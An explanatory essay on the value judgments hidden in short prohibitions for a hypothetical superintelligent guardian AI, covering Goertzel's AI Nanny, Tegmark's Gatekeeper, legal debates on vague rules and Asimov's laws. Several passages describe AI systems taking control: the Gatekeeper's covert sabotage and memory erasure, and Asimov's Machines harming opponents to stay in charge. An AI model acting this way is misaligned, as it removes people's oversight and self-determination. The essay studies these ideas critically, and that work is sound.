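# Value judgments hidden in simple prohibitions for a superintelligent guardian

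## What is a limited guardian, and what is disputed about its rule?

A limited guardian is a hypothetical superintelligent AI that has the power to enforce one or a few prohibitions on everyone but no mandate to run the rest of the world. One prohibition under discussion would have the AI prevent anyone from building unauthorized AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches human ability in every area). Another would have it stop weapons that can kill very large numbers of people. The idea is attractive because these prohibitions are short and look like something people could write, whereas an AI that governs well in general needs an account of everything people care about, which nobody has written.

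A limited guardian's rule may be longer than it looks, because applying it may require hidden value judgments. A hidden value judgment is a choice about what matters, or how much, that a rule does not state but that someone must make before the rule can be applied. For example, before a warden can enforce a town bylaw against dangerous dogs, somebody has to decide how much risk makes a dog dangerous, and how much a child's safety counts against an owner's attachment to the animal, because the bylaw doesn't say. Towns cope with these judgments because wardens share most of the residents' common sense and a court can overrule the warden, but a guardian would have no court above it.

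In the glossary of *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark defines AGI as the ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans, and superintelligence as general intelligence far beyond the human level. In *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from the same book, Tegmark (2017) argues that while machines are relatively dumb, human goals prevail in the end, and people only have to worry about how much trouble the machines cause first. With a superintelligence, the machine's goals prevail, because intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals. A superintelligent guardian will therefore enforce its rule even if the rule contains a mistake.

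### Between a genie and a sovereign

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AIs partly by how they take instructions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives, and in the fullest version it would act on a complete conception of what is good. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, the difference between them is small, and each could more or less do the other's work. The guide suggests distinguishing such systems on two scales, how far the AI acts on a set of preferences and how much say humans continue to have in what it does.

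A limited guardian has a narrow objective, like a genie, but in practice it has a sovereign's independence, because it watches everyone for decades, or forever, and handles each case as it comes. The argument that bounded tasks are easier to make safe applies to the guardian only to the extent that its job is bounded. A genie's owner can correct it before giving the next command, but the guardian's designers have to anticipate the corrections they would want to make and write them into the rule beforehand.

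Bostrom considers one remedy, a preview function, with which an AI describes what it will do before doing it. The reading-group guide gives a reason this may help less than hoped: the AI can describe only a small part of the future in a conversation. If it is wrong about people's values and does not know where, it cannot tell which details would make them object.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The idea has a forerunner in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also popularized the term "Friendly AI" for AI whose real-world plans benefit people and do not harm them. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) includes a "Sysop Scenario" (sysop is short for system operator) and mentions a superintelligence acting as the "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. But Yudkowsky asks such a system to do whatever is perfectly Friendly for an operating system to do, which presupposes the Friendliness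 that later guardian proposals hope to do without.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has founded two AI companies, suggests building a mildly superhuman AI to keep the planet under control. He says he dislikes the idea, but he worries that as technology advances, a small group needs less money, training and intelligence to do a given amount of harm, and that regulators are too slow to keep up. He would like to see a Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence past human understanding, provided that it goes well, but nobody knows how to start one that reliably does. The mildly superhuman AI would be built first, to keep control while people work on that problem.

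The nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control of a massive force of robots, and it would choose its actions by calculating which ones best serve an explicit set of goals. Goertzel lists these:

- it should be very reluctant to change its own goals;
- it should be just as reluctant to alter its own intelligence quickly;
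- within 200 years it must hand the world over to a smarter AI;
- it must help to end disease, involuntary death, and the practical scarcity of basic goods such as food, housing and computers;
- it must stop anyone from developing a technology that would keep it from achieving the rest of the list;
- it should be very reluctant to do anything whose outcome a strong majority of humans would reject if someone told them beforehand;
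- it must listen with an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals.

He presents this as a rough sketch and calls the 200-year term somewhat arbitrary. If the hard problems remain when the term ends, humanity could launch the nanny again. If somebody solves them after 20 years, everyone waits out the other 180 in reasonable comfort. He also imagines a critic asking what happens if a person spots a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody can undo the mistake, and he answers only "Oops."

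The argument for building the thing rests on five premises:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans become less and less able to monitor technology and head off disasters.
4. Creating a nanny is a significantly less difficult technological problem than creating an AI that has a predictably high probability of launching a fully positive Singularity.
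5. A permanent or very long-term constraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel classes the fifth premise as normative and the others as empirical, which he considers likely but not certain. The argument depends most on the fourth, because there would be little reason to stop at a nanny if it were as hard to build as an AI that brings about the good outcome directly. Yet he gives this premise the least support in the essay, calling it commonsensical given current science, mathematics and engineering. He later relaxed the fifth. The journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), presents the nanny as one way in which humanity might decide against superhuman AI, a possibility the philosopher David Chalmers had raised. It also allows for a nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently, as well as one that only delays it.

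The nanny is a poor test of short prohibitions. The prohibition on its list forbids whatever would threaten the nanny's other goals, so it is at least as vague as those goals. Nobody can say what it covers without first saying what counts as abolishing scarcity, or when a death is involuntary.

The nanny's task of suppressing threatening technologies also conflicts with its task of handing over to a better AI in 200 years. Readers pointed this out almost at once on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, where David Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, had posted excerpts from Goertzel's proposal. Some of the criticism there was about the majority and correction clauses, which are really about who has authority over the nanny. But a commenter who signs as jimrandomh asked how the nanny could do both tasks, since the better AI would itself be a threatening technology that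 someone would have to research and prototype. Carl Shulman replied that Goertzel probably meant "unauthorized/unsupervised advancement." This is a sensible repair, but it raises the question of who does the authorizing.

### Tegmark's Gatekeeper

Tegmark's Gatekeeper, an idea he credits to his colleague Anthony Aguirre, is much closer to a bare prohibition. It is a superintelligence whose one goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. Tegmark introduces it to fix a weakness in a different scenario, an egalitarian society in which humans run their own affairs amid abundant automation. Such a society could gradually end up building a superintelligence and so lose the self-government that made it attractive.

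In his account, the designers build in the goal so that the AI keeps it while repeatedly improving itself, up to superintelligence. The AI then uses the least intrusive surveillance it can to watch for attempts to build a rival, and meets each attempt with the least disruptive response that works. It might begin by spreading cultural ideas that praise human self-determination. If some researchers went ahead anyway, it could discourage them, then distract them, and as a last resort sabotage their work, for example by using nanotechnology to discreetly erase their memories of their progress.

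It does nothing beyond that. Tegmark says explicitly that it would not try to stop people from causing great suffering or going extinct. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a short summary for the Future of Life Institute, adds that this world would have helper robots of slightly subhuman intelligence everywhere, human-machine cyborgs, and technological progress "forever stymied." Tegmark expects the limit on progress to be controversial. If spreading life through the cosmos turns out to require superintelligent help, the Gatekeeper will have wasted the chance.

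The Gatekeeper's indifference makes it the clearer test, because it has only its ban and the instruction to interfere as little as possible. When a nanny with a mandate to end disease and scarcity goes wrong, the mandate may be to blame. Tegmark likens the nanny to another of his scenarios, a "protector god" that looks after human happiness in secret.

Even so, someone has to make a few decisions early. "As little as necessary" requires a scale of interference. Tegmark's sequence of responses supplies one, and it accepts secretly editing a scientist's memory as a last step, partly because hardly anyone would notice. Someone who thought tampering with minds was worse than openly wrecking a laboratory would derive a different sequence from the same sentence. Conn's robots stay slightly below human level although the goal forbids only superintelligence, which suggests a safety margin whose width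 the goal does not specify.

### Whether a guardian is easier than full alignment

The main disagreement is over Goertzel's fourth premise. In a 2012 chapter, *Intelligence Explosion*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), suspected that building a safe nanny is "FAI-complete", or nearly so. An FAI-complete problem can't be solved without solving every problem of building a Friendly AI. LessWrong's wiki entry on the nanny puts the claim as "most, if not all" of those problems. If that is right, building a nanny first saves little or no work.

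One of their reasons is precision. A powerful optimizer acts on the goal it actually has, and a phrase like "practical scarcity" leaves it room to act on something nobody meant. Another is stability, since an AI that rewrites itself has to keep the same goal through each rewrite. A third is that an AI represents its goals in terms of its current picture of the world, and when that picture changes, the old terms may no longer refer to the same things. "Human" is clear enough today, but Goertzel hopes eventually to exist as several copies of himself, some of them fused with AI minds. If anyone started on this early, a nanny that had to respect "a strong majority of humans" would need to know how many humans to count that person as.

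These reasons do not apply equally to the two proposals. Goertzel's nanny has a cap on rapid changes to its intelligence, which makes the stability problem milder but does not remove it. In a comment on Althaus's post, jimrandomh observed that an AI that leaves its own code alone can still drift as the world changes, along with the definitions the AI uses to interpret it. He thought the cap was a good safeguard for a short testing period, but that an AI with capped intelligence and full control of the world would still pose most of the difficulties of a full Friendly AI. The Gatekeeper has no cap, so it must keep its goal unchanged as it becomes superintelligent. This makes it harder to engineer than the nanny, even though its rule is shorter. However plausible the fourth premise is for the nanny, it does not automatically apply to the Gatekeeper.

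In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov went further and said that a nanny seems even harder than Friendly AI. He wrote that the usual arguments apply to it with similar strength, and that "it is additionally asked for a specific wish." He seems to mean that the builders of a Friendly AI can accept any good future, while a nanny's builders also need the world to be held in place for 200 years under certain restrictions.

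If a nanny has to respect everything people care about and also carry out its special assignment, Nesov is right almost by definition, because the assignment only adds to the job. The hope behind a limited guardian is that the assignment can replace the rest of the job. An AI that only blocks rival superintelligences would then not need to understand friendship or justice, because it would never affect them. Tegmark's indifferent Gatekeeper is a pure example of this idea. In a comment of a few lines, Nesov assumes that this hope fails but does not show why it must.

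Goertzel had already heard a version of the objection and called it "wholly implausible." He argues that keeping goals fixed through radical self-improvement is a very thorny problem, and that anyone who creates something massively more intelligent than themselves faces an uncertainty that is almost surely irreducible. A nanny that stays only mildly superhuman avoids the worst of both. This is a fair point about keeping the nanny's goals stable, but it doesn't show how to specify them precisely, which Goertzel treats separately and with less confidence. He calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution." He thinks the nanny's openness to the possibility that it has misread its goals should help, though he admits that it might misread that instruction too. He would also want people to get a feel for the system before giving it much power. He then changes the standard to whether the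 project is better than the alternatives.

It is right to compare the nanny with the alternatives, and a risky nanny could well be better than an unguarded race. But Friendly AI is one of those alternatives, and Goertzel sets it aside because it is much harder, which is his fourth premise. That reason is much weaker if writing down the nanny's goals takes most of the understanding of human values that a Friendly AI would need. He cannot use the comparison to excuse imprecise goals until he knows how precise they need to be.

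Another commenter, Will Newsome, hypothesized that the two sides baffled each other because they pictured AGI differently. He suggested that LessWrong regulars think of any AGI as essentially a computer program, while Goertzel and people like him think of at least some AGIs as partly like persons. A loosely worded instruction is likely to cause trouble when given to a program, but mostly not when given to a reasonable person. The hypothesis fits Goertzel's essay only in part, since Goertzel also insists that the nanny is a goal-driven machine which people should not anthropomorphize. Still, it identifies a crux of the dispute, because how exact a rule has to be depends on how sensibly the AGI would interpret it.

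### Specifying a rule and getting an AI to follow it

Much of this argument confuses the problem of specifying a rule with the problem of getting an AI to follow it. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, makes a similar distinction when he describes how Yudkowsky came to appreciate the difficulty of Friendly AI. The first issue is clearly articulating what "friendly to humans or human values" means, and the second is making an AGI retain its friendly goals as it becomes vastly more intelligent. For a guardian, specifying the rule means settling what it forbids, including in cases that nobody has thought of yet. Getting an AI to follow the rule is an engineering problem, and an AI can fail to follow even a perfect rule.

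Sorted this way, the two sides seem to disagree less directly. Muehlhauser and Salamon's demand for precise goals is about specifying a goal, their worry about self-modification is about following it, and changing concepts complicate both. Goertzel's defense of his fourth premise is nearly all about following. Critics can confuse the two problems as well. A commenter called MinibearRex argued under Althaus's post that anyone who can program specific goals into a smarter-than-human AI has presumably solved the problem of stating human values, and could then "explicitly state all of human morality." This doesn't follow, because a reliable method for installing whatever goal one writes down doesn't help one write it.

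The rule's hidden value judgments lie in its specification, and they are easiest to see if we assume the engineers succeed completely. Suppose the guardian permanently does exactly what its rule requires and never misses a violation. Goertzel is confident that it would miss nothing. He answers the worry that a nanny might fail to recognize a dangerous new technology by comparing the nanny to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps. That supervisor would no doubt see everything the chimps were making, but someone would still have to specify which projects to take away.

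## When does a short rule depend on a value judgment?

"Prevent unauthorized AGI" is three words long, but that only shows how briefly the rule can be stated to someone who already understands it. To apply the rule, a guardian needs a procedure that sorts every possible action into forbidden and allowed, and this procedure can be far longer than the rule itself. Much of the extra length may be harmless, because it concerns facts that a superintelligence could find out. Any part that depends on what people value is a problem, and distinguishing it from the factual part takes care.

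### The length of a rule and the length of its procedure

In his 2007 essay *Occam's Razor*, Yudkowsky observes that the length of an English sentence is a poor measure of complexity. He borrows an example from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who offered "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it" as the simplest explanation of anything. The sentence is short only because the listener already knows a lot about people, grudges and intentions.

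Computer science has a more careful measure, called description length or Kolmogorov complexity. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines it for a string of symbols as the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. A short loop can print a string of 10,000 ones, but a record of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. By analogy, the description length of a prohibition is the length of the shortest program that takes a description of any case and returns the right verdict.

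The measure depends on the programming language, though only up to a point. For any two general-purpose languages, the complexities K₁ and K₂ of a string x satisfy

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

where C depends on the two languages but not on x. The proof is simple. Anyone who has a short Java program can run it in LISP by adding a compiler, so the shortest LISP program is longer by the length of the compiler at most. For very long strings C hardly matters. For a single short object it can swamp everything else, and Grünwald and Vitányi consider it not very meaningful to give one object an exact complexity. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) adds that in practice C can be arbitrarily large. Nobody can therefore claim that some prohibition is 40 bits long and leave it at that.

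How short a rule can be also depends on what its interpreter already knows. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x given y as an extra input, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that any structure in y can shorten the program. For a rule, y is the interpreter's background knowledge. A reader's comment on *Occam's Razor* applies this to Norse villagers, whose picture of the world already included angry people, so a thunder god added little to it. A human park warden likewise uses a lifetime of background knowledge to interpret a bylaw. A superintelligence could acquire much of that knowledge by studying people, but it would still need a reason to decide cases as they do.

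Description length doesn't show whether a rule depends on a value judgment. A program that identifies beetles from photographs may be very long without making any moral judgments, while "a risk of one in ten thousand is acceptable" is a moral claim that takes very few bits to state.

### Facts, conventions, evaluations and weighings

Suppose a campsite has the rule "no loud music after dark." Someone who applies it may need any of four things:

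- a fact, such as how many decibels reach the nearest tent;
- a convention, where any consistent choice would do, such as whether dark begins at sunset or ten minutes later;
- an evaluation, where the choice affects something people care about, such as how much disturbance makes music loud;
- a weighing of one good against another, such as whether a wedding party may play on while a family tries to get a baby to sleep.

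Only evaluations and weighings are hidden value judgments. A rule depends on one if two people who agree on all the facts could still disagree, for moral reasons, about whether the rule applies. "Moral" here covers any view about what matters and how much. Two campers can read the same sound meter and disagree about whether the music is loud, because one thinks neighbors owe each other quiet and the other thinks they owe each other some tolerance. Conventions are neutral only within limits. Hardly anyone has a moral view about how a rule treats the ten minutes after sunset, but people would have one about two hours, because somebody would lose an evening.

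*Value-laden*, an article on the Alignment Forum (a site for research on aligning AI with human aims), describes a closely related idea. It calls a category value-laden if an agent couldn't reliably work it out without a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires. The main example is an AI that has to cure cancer without important side effects. A 5 percent rise in a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone probably isn't important, but a 5 percent rise in serotonin that noticeably changes the patient's mood probably is. We can use biochemistry to predict both changes, but not to decide which one matters. "Poison" is also value-laden, since some people would call vodka a poison and others wouldn't, even if they agreed on exactly what it does to the body.

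The article also suggests why people overlook such judgments. Readers already have human values, so the word "important" feels simple to them, much as one line of a program can call a very long routine. But the article's definition requires complicated information, and the test above does not. For example, an acceptable level of risk can be a single number, yet people who agree on every fact can still disagree about what it should be.

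### Open texture

Drafters can foresee some unclear cases. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, mentions a law requiring headlights after dark, which everyone knows will be unclear at dusk. This is ordinary vagueness, which drafters can remove by specifying a time.

Open texture is harder to fix. An ordinary word has open texture when its clear cases leave some possible cases undecided, including cases nobody has imagined. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945 with the example of a creature that looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. People could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and their past use of "cat" doesn't settle which. His contemporary J. L. Austin imagined a goldfinch that meets every known criterion for goldfinches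 and then explodes. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarizes Waismann's argument that no set of rules can settle how to apply an empirical term in all possible situations, because we cannot envisage them all.

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that Waismann's account fails to separate what a word means from what people are able to know, and that Waismann seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries. Neither objection helps a drafter much, because under any theory of meaning, people can deliberately close only the gaps they have thought of.

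Deciding an unclear case doesn't always require a value judgment. Ornithologists could classify the exploding goldfinch either way, and it would hardly matter as long as they were consistent. But Schauer imagines a statute that protects goldfinches, so the discovery makes the law uncertain too. Depending on how the bird is classified, someone may go to prison or the bird may lose its protection. These consequences turn a choice of convention into a value judgment. A guardian's rule would attach very heavy consequences to its words for decades, while people kept inventing things its authors had never heard of.

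### Vehicles in the park

The best-known debate about unclear rules concerns a ban on vehicles in a public park. The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, used this example against the American legal realists, some of whom held that rules hardly constrain judges. Hart replied that a general word must have standard instances that nobody doubts, or people couldn't communicate. These instances, such as a car for the word "vehicle", form the word's core. Bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes fall in what Hart called the penumbra, the debatable cases that have some features of the standard case and lack others.

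Hart concedes that logic cannot settle cases in the penumbra, such as whether roller skates are vehicles, because deduction only starts once somebody has classified them. A judge could define "vehicle" in every context by three features of an ordinary car: it normally runs on land, it can carry a person, and it propels itself. The ban would then cover an electric toy car but not a bicycle or an airplane. To do better, the judge needs some idea of what the rule ought to achieve.

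But Hart denies that this "ought" has to be moral. A frustrated poisoner can think that he ought to have given his victim a second dose. A Nazi court could choose its sentences intelligently, solely to terrorize the public. This limits what we can infer from cases in the penumbra. Once a rule's purpose is fixed, a new case may raise mostly factual questions. If the park ban exists only to keep the park quiet, a warden can measure the noise of roller skates, though he must still judge how much noise is too much. The larger value judgment is choosing the purpose, or choosing between conflicting purposes.

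Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, claims that even the core depends on purpose. He argues that cars are easy to exclude because a noisy car has to stay out whether the ban is meant to preserve quiet or to protect pedestrians. He then imagines local patriots who want to mount a fully working World War II truck on a pedestal in the park. Other residents think it an eyesore and invoke the ban. The truck looks like a standard vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the ban should keep it out.

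Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, is asleep sitting upright and snoring gently. Another has settled in for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the second man and released the first would really have been unfaithful to the law.

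Schauer thinks Fuller found a real problem but explained it badly. The truck is a good example only because a truck is a vehicle whatever the purpose of the ban. If the patriots had wanted to plant a memorial bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of citing the rule. So words carry meaning of their own, and sometimes that meaning produces a bad result. Schauer prefers the station example, because one could argue that a truck on a pedestal has stopped being a vehicle, whereas the passenger is certainly asleep. Schauer reports that Hart accepted in 1983 that a legal system could use purpose or intent to separate core from penumbra, but still did not think that every legal system must.

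Following the clear words of a rule sometimes gives a bad result. According to Schauer, a legal system can reasonably accept some bad results to keep judges, bureaucrats and police officers from rewriting a rule whenever they believe, perhaps mistakenly, that they know better. The designers of a guardian would face the same choice with more at stake. A guardian that follows the words of a prohibition will sometimes enforce outcomes its designers would hate, while one that follows the purpose has to decide what the purpose requires. The designers would have to weigh the harm from rigid mistakes against the harm from mistaken discretion, and they normally can't do that from the text of the prohibition alone.

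The patriots and their opponents can agree on every fact about the truck, including the state of its engine, and still disagree because they value a memorial and an unspoiled view differently. The rule therefore depends on a value judgment, even though it seemed to be about machinery.

### What players of the vehicle game decided

David Turner made an online game from the example, in which players read the ban and some instructions for interpreting it, then judge whether various cases break it. In *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, the blogger Dan Luu analyzed the answers of 36,902 people and found 9,432 different sets. The most popular set accounted for 11.7 percent of players, the next two for 8.5 and 6.5 percent, and each of the following four for about 1 percent. The median player gave exactly the same answers as 0.16 percent of the others. The second and third most popular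 sets differed only on whether a broken World War II tank in a memorial, a case much like Fuller's truck, violates the ban.

These figures make disagreement look larger than it is. Matching on every question is a strict standard. If two people had a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, they would agree on all 20 only about 12 percent of the time. Luu also gives an average agreement of roughly 0.01 percent, but this averages over sets of answers, most of which hardly anyone chose. The three most popular sets alone are enough to make two randomly picked players match at least 2.5 percent of the time.

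The players also selected themselves. Most came from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and Luu expects them to be more alike than the general population, which should make agreement easier. A larger limitation is that the data don't show why people disagreed. Two players who differ over whether an orbiting space station is "in" the park may just be using different conventions, while a disagreement about the tank is more likely to involve values. The game shows that people often classify the same described case differently, but that is only half of the test.

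Drafters also have reason to distrust their own sense that a rule is clear. In the top comment on Hacker News, a reader called every answer "crystal-clear", arguing that the ban obviously covered cars, trucks and motorcycles and obviously exempted police and ambulances on duty. Luu matches this position to the most popular set of answers, so about 88 percent of players disagreed with at least one of those answers. Another commenter, Michael Chermside, suggested asking whether different people will give the same answers, which seems a better check than asking whether the answers are clear to oneself.

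### Rules and standards

An obvious remedy is more precise wording. Legal scholars discuss this as a choice between rules and standards, which *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, but they leave the content of a standard to be decided afterwards by whoever judges the conduct. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" way is a standard. Montana had such a standard until its courts struck it down in 1998.

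Kaplow separates this question from how detailed a law is, including in a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012). The separation is useful here because a short rule is easy to mistake for a precise one. For example, a speed limit leaves little to judgment, but "drive prudently" is even shorter and leaves nearly everything to it.

Two people who agree that a car was doing 60 cannot reasonably disagree about whether it broke a speed limit of 55, so applying the limit involves no hidden value judgment. The legislators made that judgment openly when they chose 55 over 70, trading travel time against lives. In exchange for a clear rule, they accepted wrong results in some cases, because speed is only a measurable proxy for the danger the law is meant to reduce. The limit is overinclusive because it catches a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road, and underinclusive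 because it misses a reckless one doing 50 in fog.

Societies can tolerate such errors partly because they can amend the law. *Just Make a New Rule*, an essay that defends written rules against discretionary authority, argues that adding rules as gaps appear is finite and achievable work. It makes an exception for superintelligences, since humans couldn't list all the nearby strategies that a superintelligence might use to get around a rule. The people who write a guardian's rules may be unable to correct it after launch, so they would have to make the rules precise enough beforehand. If they write a standard instead, the guardian decides what the standard means, and people who want to obey have to guess what it will decide.

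### Parsing "prevent unauthorized AGI"

Each word of the prohibition leaves several parameters open. The table lists some of them, with what it would take to settle each.

| Word | Open question | What an answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | How likely must a project be to succeed before the guardian intervenes? | A weighing of false alarms against missed cases |
| Prevent | Does it intervene against an idea, a design or a half-built system? | A weighing of free inquiry against safety |
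| Prevent | What harm may it do to people while stopping them? | A weighing of that harm against the danger |
| Prevent | How small must the remaining chance of an AGI be? | A weighing of safety against intrusion |
| Unauthorized | Whose permission counts? | An evaluation |
| Unauthorized | Does permission count if someone obtained it by bribery, threats or deceit? | An evaluation |
| Unauthorized | What form must permission take? | Mostly a convention |
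| Unauthorized | Did the right people give it in this case? | A fact, once the questions above have answers |
| AGI | Which abilities count, and which humans are the benchmark? | Partly a convention, partly an evaluation |
| AGI | Does a group of narrow programs count, or a person merged with a machine? | Probably an evaluation |
| AGI | Does this particular system have the abilities? | A fact |

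Suppose two people agree that a private laboratory has a 5 percent chance of building an AGI within a year, and agree about its equipment, staff and intentions. One thinks that chance justifies seizing the equipment and the other doesn't. No further fact would settle their disagreement, so the word "prevent" contains a hidden value judgment.

Defining "AGI" in a guardian's rule requires a value judgment, even though the term looks technical. Tegmark's definition, for example, uses humans as the benchmark, and one could stipulate that this means either an average adult or the best specialist in each field. Either choice would do in a textbook, but in a guardian's rule, a lower bar might outlaw software that doctors rely on, and a higher one might let something dangerous through.

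The phrase also lists no exceptions. Hart came to believe that legal rules are always open to exceptions that nobody can list in advance, but Schauer answers that a legal system can refuse to make such exceptions. If an unauthorized AGI offered the only chance of stopping a deadly epidemic, the phrase alone wouldn't settle whether the ban still held, so someone would have to decide.

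## What do Asimov's laws show about short prohibitions?

The best-known attempt to govern powerful machines with a few short rules comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround", a story from 1942, and into the 1980s he kept writing about robots that obey the laws and cause trouble anyway. In paraphrase, the laws are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, and may not let one come to harm by failing to act.
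2. A robot must obey human orders, except those that conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, except where that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

In Asimov's stories, engineers build the laws so deeply into a robot's brain that it cannot knowingly break them. The stories therefore mostly assume that a robot will follow its rules, and the trouble usually comes from what the rules mean.

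In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool that turns out to be dangerous for robots. The Second Law (obey orders) outranks the Third (protect yourself), so Speedy should go in anyway. But the men gave the order casually, and the manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in this expensive model. At a certain distance from the pool the two laws balance, and Speedy runs around it in circles until one of the men puts himself in danger and the First Law (protect humans) overrides the other two. The written laws have a strict order of priority, but the robot weighs them against each other, using strengths that the manufacturer chose.

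### What the stories leave undefined

The plot of "Liar!" (1941) depends on what counts as "harm". Herbie is a robot that can read minds because of a mistake in his assembly. He tells the robot psychologist Susan Calvin that the colleague she loves also loves her, and he tells a mathematician that the director has resigned and named him as successor. Herbie is lying to both of them because he can see how much the truth would hurt, and he counts hurt feelings as harm. When the lies come out, they hurt people more than the truth would have. Calvin then points out to Herbie that his makers will suffer whether or not he tells them what went wrong in his assembly, and his mind breaks down.

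Herbie knows exactly what everyone feels, but he still needs a decision on whether disappointment counts as harm and how to weigh pain now against pain later.

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the First Law's clause about inaction causes the trouble. Scientists at a space station briefly expose themselves to radiation in doses they consider safe, but ordinary robots keep rushing in to pull them out, which ruins the experiments and often destroys the robots. The station therefore obtains some robots with a shortened First Law, which forbids injuring people but doesn't require rescuing them. Calvin is horrified. She explains that such a robot could let go of a heavy weight above a person, knowing it was quick enough to catch it. Letting go would therefore not injure anyone, but once the weight was falling, the robot would be free to do nothing.

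If the inaction clause stays, someone has to decide how much risk a robot should let people take, and if it is removed, someone has to decide where an action ends and its consequences begin. The second decision is more than a convention, because it determines whether a robot that drops a weight over a person and then chooses not to catch it has broken the law. A guardian's designers can't remove the clause, because a duty to prevent something is a ban on inaction.

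An article in The Conversation, written for the 75th anniversary of "Runaround", describes an everyday version of the same conflict. Care robots are supposed to help older people live independently. An older person can rationally prefer the risk of a fall to constant monitoring, but a robot that lets its owner take a steep walk breaks the First Law. The article also considers a military drone whose operator uses it to kill attackers and save his fellow citizens. The drone both follows and violates the First Law, because the law's two clauses conflict and the law doesn't rank them.

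Asimov's later robots resolve such conflicts by putting humanity as a whole ahead of individuals. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers called the Machines run the world economy. Members of a movement against the Machines keep losing their positions because of small production errors, and Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity would suffer without them, so they do a little harm to a few opponents to stay in charge. In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), robots state this reasoning as a Zeroth Law, which forbids injuring humanity or letting it come to harm and overrides the First Law. One of them, Giskard, then allows a plot that will slowly make the Earth radioactive. He believes humanity will do better if it has to leave and settle the galaxy, but he can't be certain, and the uncertainty destroys him.

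To apply the Zeroth Law, a robot must know how much good to humanity would justify a given harm to individuals, and the law doesn't specify this. The robot must also be able to tell whether humanity is better off, which is much harder to observe than a broken arm.

The remaining undefined terms concern who counts as a human being and whose orders a robot should obey. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), a robot called George Ten has to work out whose orders to follow, since a robot that obeyed everyone would obey children and criminals. His makers teach him to judge people by their minds, character and knowledge, and to ignore superficial traits. George Ten and an earlier model, George Nine, apply the test conscientiously and conclude that they are the human beings best qualified to give orders. In *Robots and Empire*, the people of the planet Solaria have taught their robots that a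 human being is someone who speaks with a Solarian accent, so the robots can attack visitors without breaking the First Law.

### Bostrom's questions

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses Asimov's laws to illustrate direct specification, which means working out what we want from an AI and writing it in as explicit rules or values. He first asks whether the First Law requires a robot to minimize the probability that any human comes to harm. If so, the other two laws never apply, because the robot could always do something more to change that probability by at least a microscopic amount.

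He then asks how a robot should balance a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many. To take an invented example, suppose a robot can choose between two plans. The first has a 10 percent chance of sinking a boat with 100 people aboard, all of whom would drown. The second exposes a million people to an independent one-in-a-million chance of death each. The first plan causes ten deaths on average, and the second causes one. But the chance that at least one person dies is only 10 percent under the first plan and about 63 percent under the second. A robot that minimizes the probability of any human coming to harm will choose the first plan, while a robot that minimizes the expected number of deaths will choose the second. The two robots agree on every probability, and both can claim to be following the First Law.

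Bostrom also asks what the words cover. Does a sadist suffer harm when someone stops him from tormenting his victim? How should a robot weigh physical pain against ugly architecture or social injustice? Why should the law protect only human beings, when animals can suffer and digital minds may be able to? Most of these questions involve hidden value judgments in the sense defined earlier. People could know everything about the sadist, for example, and still disagree about whether he has lost anything that matters.

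### Conditions for a planner

Computer scientists have tried to avoid the word "harm". In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) worried about software agents that do damage while carrying out an order. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to bring disk use below 90 percent, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

In their solution, the designer lists specific conditions using two commands. The command *dont-disturb* names a condition that the agent must never make false, such as that every file either still exists on the disk or has a copy on tape. The command *restore* names a condition that the agent may disturb while it works but should put right at the end, such as that files are compressed. The user's orders override restore conditions but not dont-disturb conditions. The agent's planning program checks the effects of each step it considers against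 the list. If deleting a file would violate a condition, the program can look for a way to avoid the violation, such as copying the file to tape first, or it can reject the step.

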